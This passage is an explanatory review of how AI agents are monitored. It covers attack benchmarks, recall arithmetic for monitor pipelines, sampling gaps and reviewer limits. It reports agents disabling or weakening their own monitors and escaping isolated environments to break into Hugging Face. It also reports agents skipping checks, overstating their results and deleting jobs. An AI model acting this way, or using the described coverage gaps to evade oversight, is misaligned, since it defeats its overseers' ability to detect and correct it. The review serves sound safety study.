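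The monitor that read one message at a time did surprisingly well on decomposition attacks, given that no single request is supposed to reveal the goal. But it read the agent's messages, and the agent often did something openly harmful long before the last request. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, a language model that labelled the windows found no action that was harmful in itself. Some of these may be the faintest cases, in which only the combination of actions is harmful, while others may contain no real harm. Pramod and colleagues left these transcripts out of the recall figures because they have no window, so the high recall is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects attacks in which every action looks innocent.

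Adding unrelated harmless requests to the decomposition attacks made little difference, lowering recall by 1 to 5 percentage points.

### Early flags and refusals

The window figures for decomposition attacks are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test transcripts. They also set thresholds on separate harmless transcripts and averaged the results over 500 random splits. With these thresholds, the monitor that used extracted quotes first flagged 36% of attacks in the window, and the one that read only the latest message first flagged 33%. The action-based monitor that read everything first flagged 26%, although it had seemed better than the single-message monitor under the original thresholds.

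Nearly all the flags outside the window came before it opened. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early flags. In 18 of them, the agent was preparing for a harmful act, for example by drafting a deceptive message it had not yet sent. These 18 counted as early only because the researchers had decided that preparation isn't harm. Two others fell on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and the remaining flag was a mistake.

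The start of the window is also uncertain. A language model from another company relabelled 40 of the transcripts and chose exactly the same message as the start in 27 of them.

Another test used 1,644 copies of harmful transcripts, cut at various points and ending with the agent refusing to continue. With most language models, the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies in which the refusal came just before the first harmful act. The agent's earlier preparation triggered these flags, since the monitors almost never flagged the refusal itself. The text-based monitor did flag the refusal, typically giving it a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10. It apparently treated a refusal that mentions fraud as confirmation that the user intended fraud.

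Pramod and colleagues count all of these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. A company might disagree if it wants to identify dangerous users rather than stop dangerous agents.

### Limits on the threshold

A false-positive rate of 10% is generous. With Gemma 4 and a limit of 2%, the three main monitors had no usable threshold in five of the six monitor-threat combinations, because too many harmless transcripts received the highest score, much as noise segments did in the saturated gravitational-wave networks.

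Coarse scores caused a similar problem for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored each message with a single whole number from 1 to 10. On decomposition attacks, the action-based Haiku monitor flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts at a threshold of 9. At 10, it flagged no harmless transcripts but caught only 55% of the attacks, and no threshold in between was available. For Gemma 4, the researchers averaged five scores, which gave them a finer choice of thresholds.

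A monitor can also stop working without an error message. In its default mode, Qwen3.6 27B used its whole output allowance on preliminary reasoning and never gave a score, so the software recorded the lowest possible score. One monitor's AUC on decomposition attacks was 0.50 in this mode and 0.97 with the reasoning switched off. The researchers point out that developers can detect this failure without labelled examples by counting how many different scores a monitor gives. Here the number had fallen from 303 to 10.

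### Predicting violations from a running record

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has read sensitive data and then makes an irreversible network request, such as sending an email, is rated "violated".

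They had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 tasks in a simulated environment, usually several times each, which produced 357 transcripts. From 285 of these they estimated P, a table of the probabilities of moving from each risk level to each other level in one step. The probability of a violation within h steps is then

Pr(violation within h steps from level i) = (Pʰ)ᵢ,violated,

where Pʰ is P multiplied by itself h times. From "mild", an agent has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at "mild" and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated", where the risk is 7% per step. The probability of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. The monitor uses a separate table for each of four task types and flags the agent when the predicted risk is too high.

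The test set contained only 72 transcripts:

| Monitor | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 17 of 38 | 19 of 34 |
| Language model, one step at a time | 20 of 38 | 13 of 34 |
| Language model, with the three latest actions | 22 of 38 | 16 of 34 |
| Running record | 36 of 38 | 4 of 34 |

The running record caught 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, at a false-positive rate of 12%. However, most of this performance may come from knowing the task type. In the full collection, violations occurred in 180 of 200 transcripts from data-handling and communication tasks, but in only 6 of 157 from system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every data-handling and communication task would catch 97% of violations at the same false-positive rate, before the agent had taken a step. Dhodapkar and Pishori did not include this rule in their comparison.

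The comparison with language models is also uneven, because the labels and the running record both depend mostly on the same rules about tools and files, which ignore what the agent writes. If an agent removes all personal details before sending an email, the transcript can still count as a violation, and a language model that reads the email and correctly clears it is scored as having missed a violation.

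The researchers also split the data by transcript, so different runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test sets. The results therefore don't show how well the monitor would do on new tasks.

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent would eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from the design of their model, in which risk can never fall and an agent can never finish its task safely. They acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop.

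### Locating ordinary errors

Researchers can also use ordinary mistakes to test whether a language model can find the bad steps in a long transcript. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts label 841 errors, such as invented facts, badly formatted tool calls and pointless repetition, in 148 agent transcripts. The transcripts from GAIA, a set of research questions, average about 290,000 tokens, and the rest, from SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, average about 620,000.

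In May 2026, Madvil, Dym and colleagues repeated the test with newer language models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They also tested their own system, which uses GPT-5.4 to evaluate each step separately and adds checks on the agent's overall behaviour. The table gives the share of reported errors that were at a step the experts had marked, and the share that also had the right error type.

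| Monitor | GAIA: right step | Right step and type | SWE-bench: right step | Right step and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole transcript (2025 test) | 55% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole transcript | 34% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole transcript | 26% | 9% | 7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, whole transcript | 29% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 82% | 62% | 86% | 64% |

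These figures measure precision, so the table doesn't show how many errors each monitor found. A monitor that reported only a few obvious errors could score well while missing most of the others.

Models did badly when they read the whole transcript at once, and newer ones did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though different teams ran the tests. About 29% of all steps in the benchmark contain an error, so picking steps at random from the whole benchmark would find an error about 29% of the time. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than this on GAIA, and it was far less accurate on SWE-bench, at 7%.

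One possible reason is that a model that reads the whole transcript has to report each error by its step's 16-character identifier, so it may detect an error but name the wrong step. GPT-5.4's score for naming the types of error was slightly higher on SWE-bench than on GAIA, at 0.50 compared with 0.43. A system that evaluates one step at a time doesn't have to identify the step, so part of its advantage may come from that rather than from better error detection.

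Madvil and colleagues also found that the experts labeled incorrect tool calls inconsistently, sometimes marking the agent's message and sometimes the tool's reply. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the company that developed the step-by-step system, and no independent group appears to have checked the system's scores.

Monitors also tend to do worse on longer transcripts. Deshpande and colleagues found a correlation of −0.38 between transcript length and a model's accuracy in locating errors. In the 2026 test, 23% to 29% of the SWE-bench transcripts exceeded the newer models' input limits. Researchers reported in May 2026 that frontier models used as monitors miss more in very long transcripts.

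Checking each step separately avoids the length limit but can miss patterns that span several steps. In one GAIA transcript with four labelled problems, the step-by-step checks found a badly formatted tool call and an invented answer, but missed a failure to find relevant information and a series of repeated attempts. Checks on overall behaviour caught both of the missed problems but not the badly formatted call. A monitor that used only one kind of check would have the same difficulty with the customer-data leak.

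### Can instructions replace training examples?

A general-purpose language model's training data covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so a developer might be able to describe what to look for in a prompt instead of collecting training examples. If that works, monitors should have much less trouble detecting unfamiliar events.

The benchmark results partly support this argument. With the prompt about the agent's action, Gemma 4 caught 94% of decomposition attacks and nearly all injections without any training on labelled attacks. Llama Guard 4, a specialised guard model, caught 83% of decomposition attacks and 49% of injections. When Pramod and colleagues replaced its usual list of harms with one written for the benchmark, it caught about 90% of decomposition attacks but only 52% of injections. A monitor trained to apply one list of harms may be unable to make much use of another.

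More capable models also follow instructions better. With the same action-based prompt, Qwen3.5 models caught 46% of injections at 2 billion parameters, 73% at 4 billion, 88% at 9 billion and 99.8% at 27 billion. Size mattered much less for MOOD's guard models, which learned from a narrow set of examples.

However, a narrow prompt can limit a monitor as much as narrow training data can. Despite its broad training, Gemma 4 had an AUC on injections of only 0.50 to 0.59 with nine of the text-based prompts, which came from earlier work on decomposition attacks. Its results with the other prompt show that it could recognise an agent that obeyed an attacker, but these nine prompts told it to look for other things.

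The action-based prompt is more general because it applies whether the danger comes from the user or from a tool. But the researchers knew about both threats when they designed the test, and they did not hold back a third threat to check whether the prompt would still work. Written principles did poorly on MOOD's held-out failures, but that test used much older language models, and a similar test with current ones could turn out differently.

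A monitor that knows what to look for can still fail when the evidence is hard to find. In the TRAIL tests, the models that read whole transcripts had the complete list of error types in their instructions, but they placed most of the errors they reported at the wrong step.

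## Monitoring of AI agents inside the laboratories

AI companies use agents for much of their own programming and research, including safety research and the training of new models. An agent with that much access could do serious harm, for example by sabotaging research into the risks it poses. The companies therefore have separate language models read the agents' transcripts and pass suspicious ones to people. This is called offline monitoring because the review takes place after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), examines the practice. The institute's researchers know of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about their offline monitoring.

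### From transcript to response

A bad transcript has to pass several stages before anybody acts on it. The system has to collect the transcript, the monitor has to flag it, later filters that remove false alarms have to keep it, and a human reviewer has to recognise the problem. Only then can the company respond, for instance by stopping the agent or undoing the damage. Recall for the whole pipeline is a product:

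overall recall = coverage × monitor recall × filter recall × reviewer recall.

Each term is the share of bad transcripts that pass a stage, out of those that reached it. If the system collects every transcript and the other three stages pass 90%, 80% and 70%, the pipeline catches about 50% of bad transcripts. If it collects only 90% of transcripts, the figure drops to 45%. Kepler's two stages combined in the same way. The later terms must be measured on transcripts that passed the earlier stages, because the filter may tend to discard the same transcripts that barely trigger the monitor.

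OpenAI described its current monitoring pipeline in a post of 29 October 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article about the post, the pipeline has four layers. The first layer uses activation probes, with a threshold low enough to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a last automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

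Training runs of the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the language model, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports. The language model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misbehaviour, so it also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. If the probes missed a new kind of misbehaviour completely, and the later layers detected 90% of the cases they received, the pipeline would catch 4.5% of all cases. The chance of catching at least one would be 99% if the behaviour occurred in 100 transcripts, but only 37% if it occurred in ten. The sample would therefore soon reveal misbehaviour common to many agents, but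 it would probably miss a single act of sabotage.

The sample also lets OpenAI estimate how many bad transcripts the probes miss. Each one found in a 5% sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic, and more if the later layers miss some.

### OpenAI's first five months of figures

OpenAI published an earlier account in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviewed coding agents' reasoning and tool use after each session. In five months, it reviewed tens of millions of transcripts and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none of the highest severity. OpenAI reported that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

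So few alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior. If there were 20 million transcripts, 1,000 alerts would be one in 20,000. In the model of two bell curves, a monitor with a false-positive rate that low and a d of 3 would catch only 19% of bad transcripts. It would need a d of about 5.2 to catch 90%. A capable language model might separate blatant cases from harmless ones that widely, but we can't tell from the number of alerts whether it does.

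OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. This compares the monitor with another detector, the employees, and it would be good evidence if they noticed a representative sample of misbehaviour. But as GovAI points out, it is weak evidence if they notice only the obvious cases. The Wenchuan earthquake detector, for example, found nearly all the arrivals that analysts had marked but probably missed most of the others. The employees' reports would not include any sabotage that an agent had hidden from its users.

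Misbehaviour short of sabotage appears to be much more common. In 2026, researchers had a language model judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, and had a second model challenge every case that the first rated severe. About 1.9% of sessions included a severe case of an agent weakening or skipping a check on its own work, and 1.8% included a severe case of an agent overstating what it had achieved. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened or skipped checks came from one user's sessions, so the rate for a typical user may be lower.

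The researchers could rate a case severe because unreviewed code reached a shared codebase, while OpenAI might not count the same case as a moderate alert. The two sets of figures therefore show how much the number of alerts can depend on a company's threshold, but they don't prove that OpenAI's monitor missed anything. The 2% figures may also be too low, because the researchers took particular care to avoid false alarms and had difficulty detecting omissions, such as a required review that the agent never started.

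OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more direct test. A model designed to work alone for long periods had misbehaved during internal use in ways that OpenAI's evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole transcript as it grows and can pause the session. It then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything the new ones missed to be low severity.

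OpenAI gives no recall figure for this result, and notes that the model did not necessarily misbehave the same way when it repeated a task. All the tasks came from failures that OpenAI had already noticed, and it had designed the new safeguards in response to such failures. The test can therefore show that the safeguards worked on known kinds of failure, but it can't measure recall for failures nobody had noticed.

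### Anthropic's tests on artificial transcripts

Anthropic gave more detail in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company uses two monitors, both built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. It covers most internal users and, for the most common agent software, reads all of the output rather than a sample. The second also reads the prompt, which contains the conversation so far. It checks everything the first monitor flags, 25% of the outputs in which a common agent takes an action, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

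The effect of sampling depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the agent takes ten actions and the monitor samples each independently at a 25% rate, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one. At a 0.2% rate, the chance is 2%. Reading one late action can be enough, because the prompt includes the earlier ones. But the monitor can read a harmful final action only by sampling that action itself.

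In Anthropic's tests, the first monitor flagged all three models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It also flagged 96% of stealthy transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent pursues a hidden harmful goal alongside an ordinary task. With direct mentions of the hidden goal removed from the agent's reasoning, the monitor flagged 97%. It flagged only 72% of single pieces of artificial reasoning. In some of those it missed, the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

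The first monitor flagged 1.2% of real internal traffic. If nearly all of that traffic is harmless, its false-positive rate is also about 1.2%, and 72% recall implies a d of about 2.8. A long transcript gives the monitor several chances to detect a problem. If its errors on different passages are independent, three suspicious passages would raise recall from 72% to 98%, which may explain why it did better on whole conversations.

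For the second monitor, Anthropic compared an early version, which gave its verdict directly, with a later one that reasoned first. These are some of the results:

| Test transcripts | Early version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
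| Broader test set, after 200,000 harmless tokens | 81% | 87% |
| Broader test set, after 400,000 harmless tokens | 77% | 87% |

The early version's recall fell from 81% to 77% as the harmless text doubled in length, while the later version's stayed at 87%. The real transcripts are the most informative, but there are only seven. The monitor flagged five of them, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 29% to 96% and might be much lower than the 100% measured on artificial transcripts.

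All these figures hold only if the agent doesn't know how to avoid the monitor. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones. The best attack got past the monitor almost every time. Anthropic concludes that recall is probably high in general but could be very low if an agent knew certain strategies.

Monitoring can still catch failures that other tests miss. Anthropic trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. An audit like those Anthropic runs before release missed the problem because the auditors never created those conditions, but the monitor detected the harmful behaviour.

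Both companies' monitors rely on agents' written reasoning, so recall measured on one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. It expects that similar declines in monitorability in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Filters and the limited time of reviewers

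Anthropic's figures cover only whether the monitor flags a transcript. A second stage then removes common false alarms from the flagged transcripts and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. The number of bad transcripts that survive the second stage could matter as much as the monitor's recall.

Suppose the monitor reads 100,000 transcripts a week and flags 1.2% of them, almost all harmless. To reduce these 1,200 flags to the 50 that reviewers can read, the filter can pass only about 4% of the harmless ones. If it separates bad from harmless flags with a d of 3, it keeps 90% of the bad ones. If traffic grows to a million transcripts a week and reviewers still read 50, the filter can pass only about 0.4% of the harmless flags, and it keeps 64% of the bad ones. Recall therefore falls as the company uses more agents, even if the monitor and filter work as well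 as before.

GovAI identifies this gap in its assessment. It concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either company's offline monitoring works from what the companies have published, and it recommends that they:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use;
2. report the share of artificial attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human reviewers;
3. report the share of those transcripts that the reviewers escalate;
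4. report the delay between an attack and its detection;
5. make artificial attacks similar to the real attacks they might face.

The first three figures, which are coverage, the combined recall of the monitor and filter, and reviewer recall, would supply every factor in the product. Whether that product applies to real events depends on the fifth recommendation. The same question arises with Kepler's injected planets.

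Late detection may be useless. Anthropic argues that offline monitoring works where the company can reverse the damage or where the damage is small compared with the benefit of discovering a misaligned model. If an agent does irreversible harm within an hour, a review the next morning can only prevent a repeat. A company could therefore report recall within an hour, a day and a week instead of a single figure.

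One reasonable objection to publishing everything is that future models may read public documents and learn where monitoring coverage is thin. Anthropic withheld the details of its known weaknesses for this reason. But an outside evaluator can examine them privately, as METR's employee did. OpenAI also hired METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for a three-week test of its security systems, and RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that they found a number of vulnerabilities. Publishing the percentage of artificial attacks that reach a reviewer would also help an agent much less than describing the gaps.

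### Do reviewers miss more when bad cases are rare?

Rarity itself can make human reviewers miss a larger share of the events they are looking for, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In baggage experiments, some participants flagged a smaller share of both dangerous and harmless bags when dangerous ones were uncommon. They had apparently begun to demand stronger evidence, since a loss of skill alone would have increased false alarms or left them unchanged.

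The model of two bell curves shows how large such a shift could be. Suppose a reviewer tries to make as few mistakes as possible, and a share p of the cases in the queue is bad. The best threshold is

z = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d.

With a d of 3, the reviewer catches 93% of bad cases when half the queue is bad, 78% when a tenth is bad and 49% when 1% is bad. If one of the 200 or so transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read each month were bad, the reviewer would have about a 40% chance of catching it. The reviewer in this example is never tired or careless, but misses more bad cases as they become rarer because when almost every case is harmless, the doubtful ones usually are too.

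A good reviewer should not flag transcripts less readily because sabotage is rare, since missing sabotage is far worse than investigating a harmless transcript. If a miss counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold when 1% of cases are bad is about the same as when half are bad and both errors count equally, and recall returns to 93%. It is unclear whether reviewers would keep to such a threshold after months of false alarms.

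Transcript review also differs from baggage screening in ways that could weaken the effect. Reviewers can spend much longer on a case, look up related evidence, and may see why the monitor flagged it. The filters also raise the share of bad cases in the queue, and the effect depends on that share. But a summary that leaves out the crucial detail would lower recall however alert the reviewer was. Experiments with X-ray images can't show which of these influences is strongest.

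A laboratory can measure how often its reviewers catch bad transcripts by planting artificial cases in the queue and counting how many they escalate, as GovAI's third recommendation requires. But planted cases also make bad transcripts more common. Planting five in every 50 transcripts would raise the share of bad ones to at least 10%, so reviewers might do better during the test than after it. Planting cases permanently would avoid this problem and might keep reviewers alert to real ones, though it would take some of their time.

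### Incidents with and without a monitor

An incident counts as a monitor's miss only if a monitor read the transcript and failed to flag it. The best-known case of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Diario TI reports that OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors in those evaluations. The breach therefore provides no evidence about the monitors' recall, but it does show that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities ran without them.

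OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so the replay tested the system on an event its designers already knew about. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

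An incident in September is better evidence because the monitors were running at the time. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This one success shows that the pipeline can work from start to finish on a real event, but not how many similar events it would catch.

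Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had accessed outside systems without authorisation during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, notes that Anthropic began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The delay alone doesn't show whether a monitor had read and cleared those transcripts or no monitor had read them.

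In the search that followed, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but the AI agents it used for the search overlooked a set that should have been included. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. At that scale, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 48,000 false alarms.

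The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's second such report, describes another case at the company, involving an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. An agent working for this employee deleted a large number of computing jobs, and colleagues learned of the agent only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

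The same post describes a gap in Anthropic's checks on people's use of its models. For 11 months, the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests were off for outside contractors who rate the models' answers. The setting that disabled them also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so the lack of flags was no evidence that misuse hadn't occurred. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges. A later review of stored transcripts found no worrying misuse.

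Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. Whether the remaining gaps matter depends on how agents behave in them. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable its monitoring, but thought its model was unlikely to exploit them. It therefore treated incomplete coverage as a roughly fixed reduction in recall. On that view, a monitor with 80% recall and 90% coverage catches 72% of bad transcripts.

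This assumption became harder to defend in October, at least for OpenAI's own models, when the company reported that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. Either way, if agents are more likely to misbehave in the sessions where they switch monitoring off, the share of sessions monitored overstates the share of bad transcripts that a monitor reads. If a tenth of sessions go unmonitored but contain half of the bad transcripts, a monitor with 80% recall catches 40% of all bad transcripts,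 instead of the 72% it would catch if they were spread evenly across sessions.
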